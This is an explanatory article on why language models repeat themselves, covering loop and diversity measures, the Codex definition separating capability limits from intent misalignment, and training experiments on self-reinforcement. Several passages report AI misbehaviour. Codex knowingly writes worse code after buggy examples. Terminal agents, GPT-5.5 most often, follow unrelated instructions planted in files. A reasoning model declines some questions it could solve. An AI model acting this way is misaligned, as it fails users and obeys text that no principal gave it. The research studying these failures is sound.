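# Repeated outputs in language models: telling capability limits from alignment failures

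## What repeated output is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants, coding tools and translation services run on such programs, which sometimes repeat themselves. A model may write one sentence over and over until it reaches its length limit, fill a list with a single idea in different words, or give everyone who asks for a joke the same one. Researchers call this repetition, looping or degeneration when it happens within one text, and lost diversity or mode collapse when it happens across many.

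Human writers almost never repeat whole sentences in a row. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues found a consecutive sentence repetition rate of 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Yet a model they trained on the same collection wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and kept repeating it. The text alone does not show whether the model could have written anything better. Investigating that first requires an exact description of what repeats, how much, and under which settings.

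### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. That token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. The process ends when the rule picks a special end-of-output token or the output reaches its length limit.

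Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast she ate" and only three tokens can come next: "toast" with probability 0.5, "eggs" with 0.3 and "porridge" with 0.2. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it always picks "toast". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that they add up to 1 again.

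| Token | Greedy (T = 0) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 100% | 65.8% | 50% | 41.5% |
| eggs | 0% | 23.7% | 30% | 32.2% |
| porridge | 0% | 10.5% | 20% | 26.3% |

Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.7, this removes "porridge" and leaves "toast" with a 62.5% chance of being picked and "eggs" with a 37.5% chance.

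The decoding rule strongly affects how often loops appear. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model 50 tokens from Wikitext-103 and let it write 200 more. By their measure, 26.6% of the outputs were repetitive under greedy decoding and 5.9% under top-p sampling with p = 0.9. Greedy decoding can reveal loops, but it can't be used to measure how varied a model's answers are, because it returns the same output each time for the same prompt, apart from changes caused by small numerical differences in the hardware.

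### The training stages

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents but has not been trained to answer requests. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model. Its base version was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens.

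All training after that is called post-training, and it produces a tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a far smaller set of prompts with suitable responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. For mathematics and code, the score can depend only on whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests.

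Distillation means training one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, wrote. It often supplies the data for supervised fine-tuning. The "Think" branch of Olmo 3 trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The result is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

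A model's repetition rate can change greatly between training stages. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that a small reasoning model looped in 15.74% of outputs after mid-training (a late phase of pretraining), 14.98% after supervised fine-tuning, 4.32% after DPO and 0.36% after reinforcement learning. Liquid AI measured these rates itself on its own prompts, but they show why a rate means little unless the reader knows which checkpoint (saved version of the model) produced it.

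### Four forms of repetition

A loop is repetition within one output that the model does not stop on its own. In a tight loop, the model repeats exactly the same tokens. For example, a model asked for a story about a lighthouse might write "the lamp turned the lamp turned the lamp turned" until it reaches its length limit.

In a soft loop, a model continues a list or other structure, but the entries become the same answer in different words. For example, a model asked for thirty uses for a brick offers "prop a door open", "stop doors from closing" and "keep the door ajar", and goes on numbering.

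In a doom loop, the model repeatedly corrects itself on one point, in new words each time, without settling it. For example, when asked how many days lie between two dates, it writes: "That makes 30. But the first day counts as well, so 31. Hold on, 'between' leaves the first day out, so 30. Then again, a calendar would include it." It keeps switching between 30 and 31 until it reaches the output limit.

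In mode collapse, a model's separate responses to the same prompt are nearly alike, even though many good answers exist. For example, twenty people might each ask for a name for a café by the sea, and nineteen of them get some version of "The Salty Anchor".

Tight, soft and doom loops are faults within one output, so a single text is enough to show them. The model computes each next token from text that includes the earlier repeats. The café answers are separate responses to the same prompt, and no answer is computed from the earlier ones. Each is a good name, so somebody who asks once can't notice a problem. The fault is that the answers vary too little, and an observer has to collect several samples to see it.

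A model can begin a loop by repeating an idea in different words and later repeat the same words. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, working on a competition problem about sorting twelve letters into two-letter words. The model counts the possible pairings correctly. It then explains several times, in different words, that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order, and later gets stuck repeating one such statement verbatim. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that in loops of whole sentences, the content starts repeating before the wording does.

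Sources use different names for these kinds of repetition. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* uses "doom loop" for a single span of text that recurs until the model runs out of room, which is a tight loop in the terms above. The company uses the same label for its stage-by-stage figures. Duan and colleagues divide loops into statement loops, in which sentences recur, and numerical loops, in which digits cycle during a long calculation.

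### Measures for a single text

Most loop measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The simplest is the share of n-grams that repeat an earlier one:

share of repeated n-grams = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams ÷ number of all n-grams)

If each word is one token, the text "the lamp turned the lamp turned the lamp turned slowly" has ten tokens. It contains eight 3-grams, of which four are distinct: "the lamp turned", "lamp turned the", "turned the lamp" and "lamp turned slowly". The share of repeated 3-grams is therefore 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. A text without repeats scores 0, and a text that keeps repeating a short phrase gets closer to 1 as it grows longer. Xu and colleagues used this measure with 4-grams.

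Lee and colleagues measure how much of a text one phrase takes up. For an n-gram that occurs c times in a text of L tokens,

coverage = n × c ÷ L

and the score of the text is the coverage of its dominant n-gram, the one with the highest value. In the lamp text "the lamp turned" occurs three times, which gives 3 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.9. Lee and colleagues then report the percentage of outputs whose coverage reaches a fixed threshold, and that is the repetition rate behind their comparison of greedy and top-p decoding. The formula has a flaw with very short cycles, because overlapping occurrences each count in full. In a text that consists of the word "ha" ten times, the 2-gram "ha ha" occurs nine times, and the coverage comes to 1.8. Counting only occurrences that do not overlap brings it back to 1.

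A related measure is the share of tokens that already occurred among the ℓ tokens just before them. With ℓ = 3, six of the ten lamp tokens do, so the score is 0.6. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) compute this share and the share of repeated n-grams over a sliding window of recent tokens, so that both can be measured while the model is still writing.

A yes-or-no rule is more convenient than a score for counting loops across thousands of outputs. Threshold detectors flag an output if some n-gram occurs at least k times. Pipis and colleagues set n = 30 and k = 20 for reasoning models. Liquid AI flags an output when a section repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters.

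### Measures across several samples

Researchers measure mode collapse by drawing K answers to one prompt and comparing them with one another. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and removed the chain of thought so that they compared only the final answers.

Their main measure uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The mean pairwise distance is then

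D = 1 − (average cosine over all pairs of answers)

The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of distinct answers. One arranges them in a K × K table, divides every entry by K, finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K of the resulting matrix, and computes

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where eigenvalues of zero contribute nothing. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and behave like the shares of separate groups of answers. The score is 1 when all answers are identical and K when all are unrelated.

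Suppose four people ask for the café name and get "The Salty Anchor", "Salty Anchor Café", "The Salty Anchor Café" and "Low Tide". For simplicity, assume the three anchor names have a cosine of exactly 1 with each other and 0 with "Low Tide". Of the six pairs, three have distance 0 and three have distance 1, so D = 0.5. The eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the Vendi score is exp(0.216 + 0.347), or about 1.75. The score is below 2 because the two names are not equally common. If each name had come up twice, D would be 0.67 and the Vendi score exactly 2. Both measures are calculated from the same cosines, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues point out.

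Other measures look at wording alone. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD, compares the number of distinct n-grams in the whole set of answers with the number that chance would produce in a set of that size. With U distinct n-grams out of M in total and a vocabulary of V tokens,

EAD = U ÷ [V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^M)]

Karouzos and colleagues average this over n from 1 to 5. The denominator adjusts for length, because longer answers contain more distinct n-grams even if they contain no more ideas.

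### Where the measures mislead

Plenty of good text contains repetition. Xu and colleagues note that names and set phrases recur throughout an encyclopedia article. Program code reuses the same lines, songs have refrains, and a case-by-case search may use the same sentence for every case, changing only the number. A song that ends with the same long line four times would satisfy Liquid AI's rule.

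A loose threshold can produce many false positives. Pipis and colleagues tested two rules on greedy outputs from QwQ-32B. Their strict rule flagged 4% of the outputs, while a rule that requires a 10-gram to appear ten times flagged 49%. They also read outputs from the models they tested that were flagged only by the looser rule. Nearly all were false positives, such as a solution that kept using one algebraic expression.

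Judging whether repetition serves a purpose requires reading the prompt. De Negri and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge outputs from three open instruction-tuned models, which were cut off at 4,096 tokens. They suggested that the judge check whether deleting every occurrence but the first would remove information that the task needs. If it would, the repetition counts as real enumeration. Repetition that the user asked for is also acceptable, unless it runs well past the requested amount. Human reviewers confirmed between 97% and 99% of the judge's verdicts of degeneration, depending on the model, and most of the 17 they overturned were enumerations or brute-force searches. The rate at which the judge misses loops is harder to estimate, because it read only outputs that had hit the length limit and passed just seven of those in the reviewed sets, one of them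 wrongly.

The opposite error is to miss a loop because its wording changes. The three brick entries above, run together, make twelve words and ten distinct 3-grams, so the share of repeated 3-grams is 0 although the list contains one idea. A doom loop in fresh words can pass a threshold detector for the same reason. De Negri and colleagues set a repeated-n-gram rule to flag at most 5% of healthy validation outputs. Among loops that the judge and the reviewers agreed on, the rule caught 99% of those from one model, Apertus, but only 81% of those from Llama. The judge's instructions count a template that has stopped advancing as degeneration, and exact matching's inability to detect this may explain part of the shortfall. One remedy is to compute embedding distances between the entries of a single list, or between successive sentences. A soft loop or a doom loop should show up as a run of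 very small distances.

Rewording also misleads diversity measures and can reverse their results. On prompts for short stories, EAD rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think model's stories were much more varied in vocabulary than the base model's but more similar in meaning.

Two answers on the same subject can have similar embeddings and still contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also ran a classifier that estimates, for each pair of answers, the probability that one implies the other and the probability that they conflict. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested questions, the Think model's embedding distance was 78% below the base model's, yet its answers contradicted each other more than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected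 a real range of views or incoherence.

Low diversity is not a fault when only one answer is right. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, sixteen answers from the tuned models amounted to about 1.3 effective answers. Some of a base model's variety also consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separate these out by computing the embedding distance twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as a required format, 83.4% of the fall in diversity remained among correct answers, compared with less than 10% on the programming test HumanEval.

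All of this makes rates from different studies hard to compare. Under the strict rule of Pipis and colleagues, OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of cases and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another distilled reasoning model, in 49%. Under the 10-gram rule, OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more often, in 84% of cases compared with 74%. The prompts matter at least as much. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems in long arithmetic and recursive puzzles, to provoke loops. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 62% of cases on LoopBench, but in only 6.67% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 49% that Pipis and colleagues report for the same model also comes from AIME problems, from 2024 and 2025, but they used greedy decoding and a different detector.

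## What would make a repetition a capability limit or an alignment failure

To find out whether a model could have avoided a repetition, researchers need a definition of ability that does not depend on the failed output. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) proposed a testable definition in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They studied Codex, a group of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub.

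### The Codex definition

Chen and colleagues call a model capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even if that capacity is latent. Either of these conditions is enough to establish it:

- Someone can get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than pretraining used, by altering its internal parts, or by another technique that brings out an existing ability without adding a new one.
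- The model can do some other task that it could not do without doing this one.

Suppose a model outputs B when the user would prefer A. The model is "intent misaligned" if it can output A (the ability condition) and can tell situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B (the recognition condition). If a model fails at a task because it lacks the ability, Chen and colleagues call it incompetent rather than misaligned.

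They present these as sufficient conditions and add that the definition has unresolved problems. A model may have an ability that nobody has managed to elicit, so one that doesn't meet the conditions may still be misaligned.

### The experiment with buggy code

Chen and colleagues tested the definition on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Each problem has a description of what a Python function should do, a reference solution and tests. The experiment used 158 problems, although the main text gives the size of the set as 164. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character. Such code often runs without an error message but returns wrong results.

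Each prompt ended with the description of a problem for Codex to solve. Some prompts had no examples. The others first gave three other problems, drawn at random from the 30, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy. Some prompts contained an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.2 and ran the tests on Codex's code.

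Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

The results after correct examples show that the model meets the ability condition, because the same model solved more of the same problems. The evidence for the recognition condition is weaker, because Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to detect the instruction. The gap may grow with model size because larger models are better at matching the code around them, including its bugs. It may also grow because small models have fewer correct solutions to lose. With one attempt per problem and no examples, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of HumanEval problems,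 and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8%.

Chen and colleagues thought the most important alternative explanation to rule out was that buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that the model can't write good code after seeing them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. The effect of the instruction slightly supports their view. The buggy examples were still in the prompt when the instruction helped, so the part of the gap that it closed can't be due to the model being unable to write good code after seeing them.

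### Why one success counts for more than many failures

A single good output is strong evidence that a model can do the task, provided it is unlikely to be luck. A correct twenty-line program almost never happens by chance, but a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A hundred bad outputs are much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because a different prompt or another sample might have worked.

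If a model succeeds on each sample with probability p, the chance that n independent samples all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems on which the largest Codex model succeeded with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the hardest, 100 samples would all fail about 61% of the time. After 50 failures in a row, a 95% confidence interval still includes success rates of up to 5.8%. Across all of HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, but 70.2% when it needed only one correct sample out of 100.

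Ability is therefore a matter of degree. Pipis and colleagues had a small student model and its teacher continue the same text on one contest problem. A useful step appeared in 1 of the student's 50 continuations and 34 of the teacher's 50. The student can produce such a step, but too rarely to be relied on. We need some threshold for ability, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability and would otherwise count as capable of writing anything.

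*Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies when reasoning models should give up on a problem, counts a question as solvable for a model if more than half of the model's sampled answers are correct. By that rule the Codex problem with p = 0.17 is unsolvable, although ten samples would include a correct program about 84% of the time. A success rate, reported with the prompt and sampling settings, is more informative than a statement that the model can or cannot solve the problem.

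### Applying the conditions to a loop

To classify a loop as a capability limit or an alignment failure, an investigator has to decide what the model should have written instead of the repeated text. Suppose a small model loops on a contest problem. It may well be unable to write a correct solution, but it may be able to say briefly that it has not found one. The same loop can then be a capability limit, because the model can't solve the problem, and also an alignment failure, because it could have stopped and said so.

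Some evidence suggests that whether a model can solve a problem doesn't fully determine whether it stops when it should. *Knowing When to Quit* sorts the responses of Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, by whether the model could solve the question and whether it answered. In 20% of cases the model answered a question that it could not solve, and in 3.4% it declined one that it could. These figures concern wrong answers and refusals, but Pipis and colleagues studied loops. They noticed that Phi-4 reasoning models often find the answer, present it and then endlessly repeat sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." These models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. Weak mathematical ability can't explain a loop that begins after the model has solved the problem, but difficulty with ending the output still could.

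The answer also depends on where in the text the test begins. Lee and colleagues gave a model a passage that repeated one sentence many times, and found that the probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly approached 1 as the copies accumulated. A model may therefore have a good chance of moving on before the first repeat but almost none after the tenth. To test whether the model could have avoided the loop, we have to restart it from the original prompt, because restarting from inside the loop only tests whether it could have escaped.

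To succeed in either test, a model must do more than avoid repetition. The ability condition requires a continuation that the user would want. At a very high temperature, almost any model will leave a loop because random tokens break the pattern, but the text that follows may be nonsense.

To test the recognition condition, researchers can compare a model's responses to requests that call for repetition and requests that do not. If the model repeats when asked to and usually moves on in a story, it can tell the two apart. Researchers can also show a model its own looped output and ask whether it meets the request. A correct answer shows that the model can recognize a loop when asked about one, but the same information may not influence the next token while the model is looping. For this condition, the Codex definition requires only the ability to recognize the difference, so a model could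 count as misaligned even if that information played no part in producing the output.

### Applying the conditions to mode collapse

Mode collapse fits the definition less easily, because Chen and colleagues compare one output with one preferred output. Each of the similar café names is good by itself, so A has to be a property of the whole set of answers. A researcher might require that twenty separate answers have a Vendi score of at least ten.

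Asking for twenty different names in one prompt only partly tests a model's ability to vary its answers. If the model can write twenty good names, a lack of suitable names isn't the cause of its mode collapse. But as it writes the list, the names it has already used are in its context, which isn't the case across separate conversations. To vary its answers there, it must spread its probability over many names from the start, and the list doesn't prove that it can do so evenly.

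The recognition condition requires the model to tell open requests from requests with one right answer. If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked an arithmetic problem, and the same name every time it is asked for a name, it may be unable to tell the two kinds of request apart, or it may be able to and still not vary the names. Only the second case is an alignment failure.

### Robustness failures and decoding or serving faults

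The worry about unfamiliar code in the Codex experiment applies even more to loops. Buggy code is common on GitHub, but people almost never write the same sentence fifty times in a row, so a long loop is an unusual input that the model produced itself. A model that writes well in general but cannot recover from fifty copies of a sentence has a robustness failure at that point, whatever caused the first few copies.

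A decoding or serving fault comes from outside the model's trained weights, or from changing those weights to make the model cheaper to run. Greedy decoding gives the same café name every time even if the model's probabilities are well spread. A missing stop token can make a chat model carry on after a finished answer. Pruning, the setting Lee and colleagues study, removes weights to make a model smaller and can introduce loops that the original model did not have. The test is to correct the suspected fault, change nothing else, and see whether the repetition stops.

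That test needs some care with temperature, because changing the temperature can hide a flaw in the model's probabilities that the temperature didn't cause. Looping fell as temperature rose in all the open reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested, and many providers recommend avoiding low temperatures for this reason. But at high temperatures the student models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, and the researchers describe temperature as a stopgap.

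| Verdict | Wanted output on ordinary inputs | Wanted output on this input, with good elicitation | Model can tell what is wanted | Repetition after correcting settings and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | No | No | Yes or no | Continues |
| Robustness failure | Yes | No | Yes or no | Continues |
| Alignment failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continues |
| Decoding or serving fault | Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Stops |

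The table is a simplification, because each "yes" or "no" stands for a success rate and several causes can contribute to one failure. It also has no row for a model that can produce the wanted output but can't infer that the user wants it. That case is closest to a capability limit, specifically in understanding the request.

### Measuring ability and alignment separately

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, draw a similar distinction for terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They took 89 existing tasks, removed a necessary detail from the user's instruction in each, and put it where the agent would come across it, such as in a comment in a file. They placed an unrelated instruction beside it, such as one to create a marker file. The agent should use the detail and ignore the unrelated instruction.

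They then calculated two rates. Cue utilization, U, is how often an agent completes the altered task after seeing the missing detail, counting only tasks that the same agent can solve with the full instruction. Distraction resistance, R, is how often it leaves the unrelated instruction alone after seeing it. The alignment score is the product:

T = U × R

GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the original tasks, the most of the ten models tested, and had the highest cue utilization at 85%. Its distraction resistance was only 27%, which brought its alignment score down to 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70% of the original tasks and scored 72% for alignment. Qwen-3.6-35B solved 31% but scored 37% for alignment, higher than GPT-5.5.

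Counting only tasks that the agent can already solve prevents a lack of skill from looking like misalignment. A study of loops could likewise count loops only on prompts that the same model completes properly under other conditions. Distraction resistance is harder to interpret. Ignoring an irrelevant instruction takes no technical skill, but an agent might not be able to tell that it is irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 94% of the distractions, so their irrelevance was detectable, but this does not show that GPT-5.5 could detect it.

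### Whether a base model can be misaligned

Base models, which nobody has trained to serve a user, also loop. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base continued ten opening texts without further input and settled into repetitive or empty text within a few hundred tokens. One output repeated "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens, and others were a table of three-digit numbers and the answer key to an English exam. When the researchers ran the model inside a scaffold, a surrounding program that intervenes in the writing, its average coherence score from Claude Opus 5 as judge rose from 2.52 to 6.02. The judge read only text that the model had generated, so the model could evidently write better than it did without the scaffold.

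A model whose only task is to continue text can still be misaligned under the Codex definition, which depends on what the user prefers and what the model can do, not on what it was trained to do. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned with its users even though it had learned only to predict the next token. They expected this because its training rewards continuing confused code with more confused code, whether or not the model could do better.

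However, the definition requires a user with a preference and some sign of that preference in the prompt. A writer who uses a base model to draft a story has a preference. If a researcher lets the model continue from an opening sentence to see what happens, it is unclear what A would be, and an exam answer key may be a reasonable continuation of some documents. In that case, it is more accurate to call the loop an error in what the model has learned about text than an alignment failure.

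### Objections to the concept

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that misalignment can become a catch-all explanation for failure. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal or an outcome the user would have approved of. If people work out the intention only after seeing the result, they can call almost any bad result unintended. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time, and concludes that the target has to be fixed beforehand.

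Someone who sees twenty similar café names can make the mistake of deciding only then that the model should have varied them. Writing down the prompt, the wanted output, the measure and the threshold before drawing any samples avoids this. Großmann accepts that people can specify explicit targets for narrow tasks, and "finish the story without repeating a sentence four times" is one such task.

His further argument, that human values do not single out one target, is harder to answer for mode collapse. A model that suggests "The Salty Anchor" to twenty café owners on the same coast follows each owner's instruction, but it may not serve their interests, since they would all like a distinctive name. Following instructions and serving interests are both reasonable targets, and they lead to opposite verdicts on whether the repetition is an alignment failure. Choosing one target in advance makes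 the claim testable, but that choice is still a judgement about what the model is for.

A loop can be an alignment failure even if the model has no hidden aim, and a model that writes "the lamp turned" five hundred times is hardly pursuing one. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) distinguishes an AI that is misaligned because it consistently pursues the wrong goal from one whose actions serve no consistent goal. Chen and colleagues were unsure to what extent a model like Codex has intentions, and wrote their conditions in terms of outputs and abilities. Calling a loop an alignment failure in this sense means only that the model could have written what the user wanted and could tell that the user wanted it.

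### Systematic and inconsistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how far the failures of AI models are consistent. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when the answers vary but are right on average.

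Suppose a question has four options, of which B is correct, and each option gets a 1 if the model picks it and a 0 if not. A model that always picks C has a squared error of 2, with 1 for not picking B and 1 for picking C. All of this error is bias, so the error-incoherence is 0. A model that picks each option a quarter of the time has an average squared error of 1.5. Half of that is bias and half is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.5. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of this split between bias and variance, but found similar patterns with squared error.

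The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. This does not show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. A long argument may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model writes it.

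The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but equally or slightly less consistent on the hardest ones. In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged.

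On this evidence, many failures of capable models look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal, which is a reason not to assume that a loop has a purpose. But the split is not enough to tell a capability limit from an alignment failure. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, points out that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a tendency to do the wrong thing. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0, which Hägele and colleagues associate with systematic misalignment.

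The measure has further problems when applied to repetition. Greedy decoding removes nearly all variance, so a loop it produces looks systematic whatever the cause. In mode collapse, the problem is too little variance, and there is no single correct café name to measure bias against. The measure also compares separate samples, while a loop occurs within one. A reply to the blog post on behalf of the paper conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word for consistency across samples, and that the work had not examined whether errors within a single transcript resemble each other.

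Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. Codex's bugs are mostly the second kind, because its training encouraged it to continue buggy code with more buggy code. A base model that repeats one sentence for two thousand tokens has departed from the human text it learned from, so better instructions about what users want would not address the cause. A tuned model could have either kind, since post-training may have failed to teach varied answers or may have rewarded uniform ones.

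## Controlled training experiments on why loops arise

Researchers cannot tell from a finished model which part of its training produced a loop, so they train their own models, change one part of the data or procedure, and compare the outputs. They have to explain both why a loop starts and why it continues.

### Why a loop continues

Xu and colleagues fed their 750-million-parameter model, trained on Wikitext-103, one sentence at a time, each followed by up to 100 copies of itself. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to every token in every copy. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

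In all three sets, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability the second time a sentence appeared than the first. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It happened even with sentences made of random words, but it was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, the kind greedy decoding tends to produce.

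Self-reinforcement is a better explanation for why loops continue than for why they start. After a sentence appears once, the probability of repeating it may rise but still be far below the probability of generating something new.

Xu and colleagues then tried to train the effect away with a method called DITTO. They continued the model's training on an equal mix of ordinary text and artificially repeated sentences. For a token with probability Pₙ in copy n of a sentence, the loss was

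loss = −ln(1 − |Pₙ − λPₙ₋₁|)

which is smallest when the probability falls by a factor of λ with each copy. With λ = 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. This took 10,000 training steps, after up to 150,000 steps of ordinary training. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated 4-grams fell from 44.2% to 22.0%, and the share of repeated sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts human text, fell slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3. So a model of the same size could loop much less without getting worse at prediction.

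Training can also reduce loops without removing self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues tested unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of tokens that the text already contains. One version cut repeated sentences to 0.05%, but its texts often had little to do with the prompt, and the model still showed self-reinforcement when the researchers fed it repeated sentences. Xu and colleagues say they have not found the deeper reasons for self-reinforcement, which might lie in the network's architecture or in language itself.

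### Repetition in the training data

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested whether repetitive training text causes repetitive output. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets, including Wikitext-103, court documents and scientific papers, by their share of repeated 2-grams. They then split each sorted dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words, trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part, and tested all six on the same prompts. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they repeated more than ten times as much as their training text.

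Sorting by repetition may also sort by subject or style, so this result alone does not show that repetition is the cause. Li and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on complete datasets. GPT-2 uses earlier words through a mechanism called attention. During training, they randomly hid 60% of the repeated phrases from attention, so the model could not use them to predict what came next. They called this repetition dropout. For comparison, they trained other models while hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the share of repeated 2-grams in the models' greedy outputs.

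| Training text | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| FreeLaw (court documents) | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

Hiding repeated phrases reduced repetition far more than hiding random tokens did. It also made the models worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity on Wikitext-103 from 22.0 to 28.3. A model predicts better when it can copy names and subject words from earlier in the text. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrence of a subject word from an ordinary GPT-2 model, the word's probability dropped noticeably. Hiding earlier occurrences of grammatical words and set expressions made almost no difference.

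On this account, self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning to copy. Li and colleagues point out that subject words in ordinary articles also tend to be more probable at their second appearance than at their first. The models trained with repetition dropout still repeated some phrases but did not get stuck in endless loops. The two accounts are compatible, since the data can explain why models copy and self-reinforcement can describe what copying does inside a loop. The findings differ more on the remedy. In Li and colleagues' comparison, DITTO reduced repeated 4-grams only from 32.6% to 28.3%, while Xu and colleagues had reported a fall by half. The two studies used different models and output lengths, so it is unclear how much DITTO helps in general.

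Li and colleagues also tested whether larger models and instruction data reduce repetition. Among Meta's open OPT models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then only slowly, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a lot. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model's output, 47.8% of 2-grams were repeats. This fell to 15.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers in which 5.5% of 2-grams are repeats. It rose to 54.1% after the base model was instead fine-tuned on 50,000 instruction examples built from Wikitext-103, in which 10.3% are repeats. Training on instructions therefore does not reduce repetition by itself. The two datasets also differ in what they ask the model to write, so the amount of repetition in them may not account for the whole gap.

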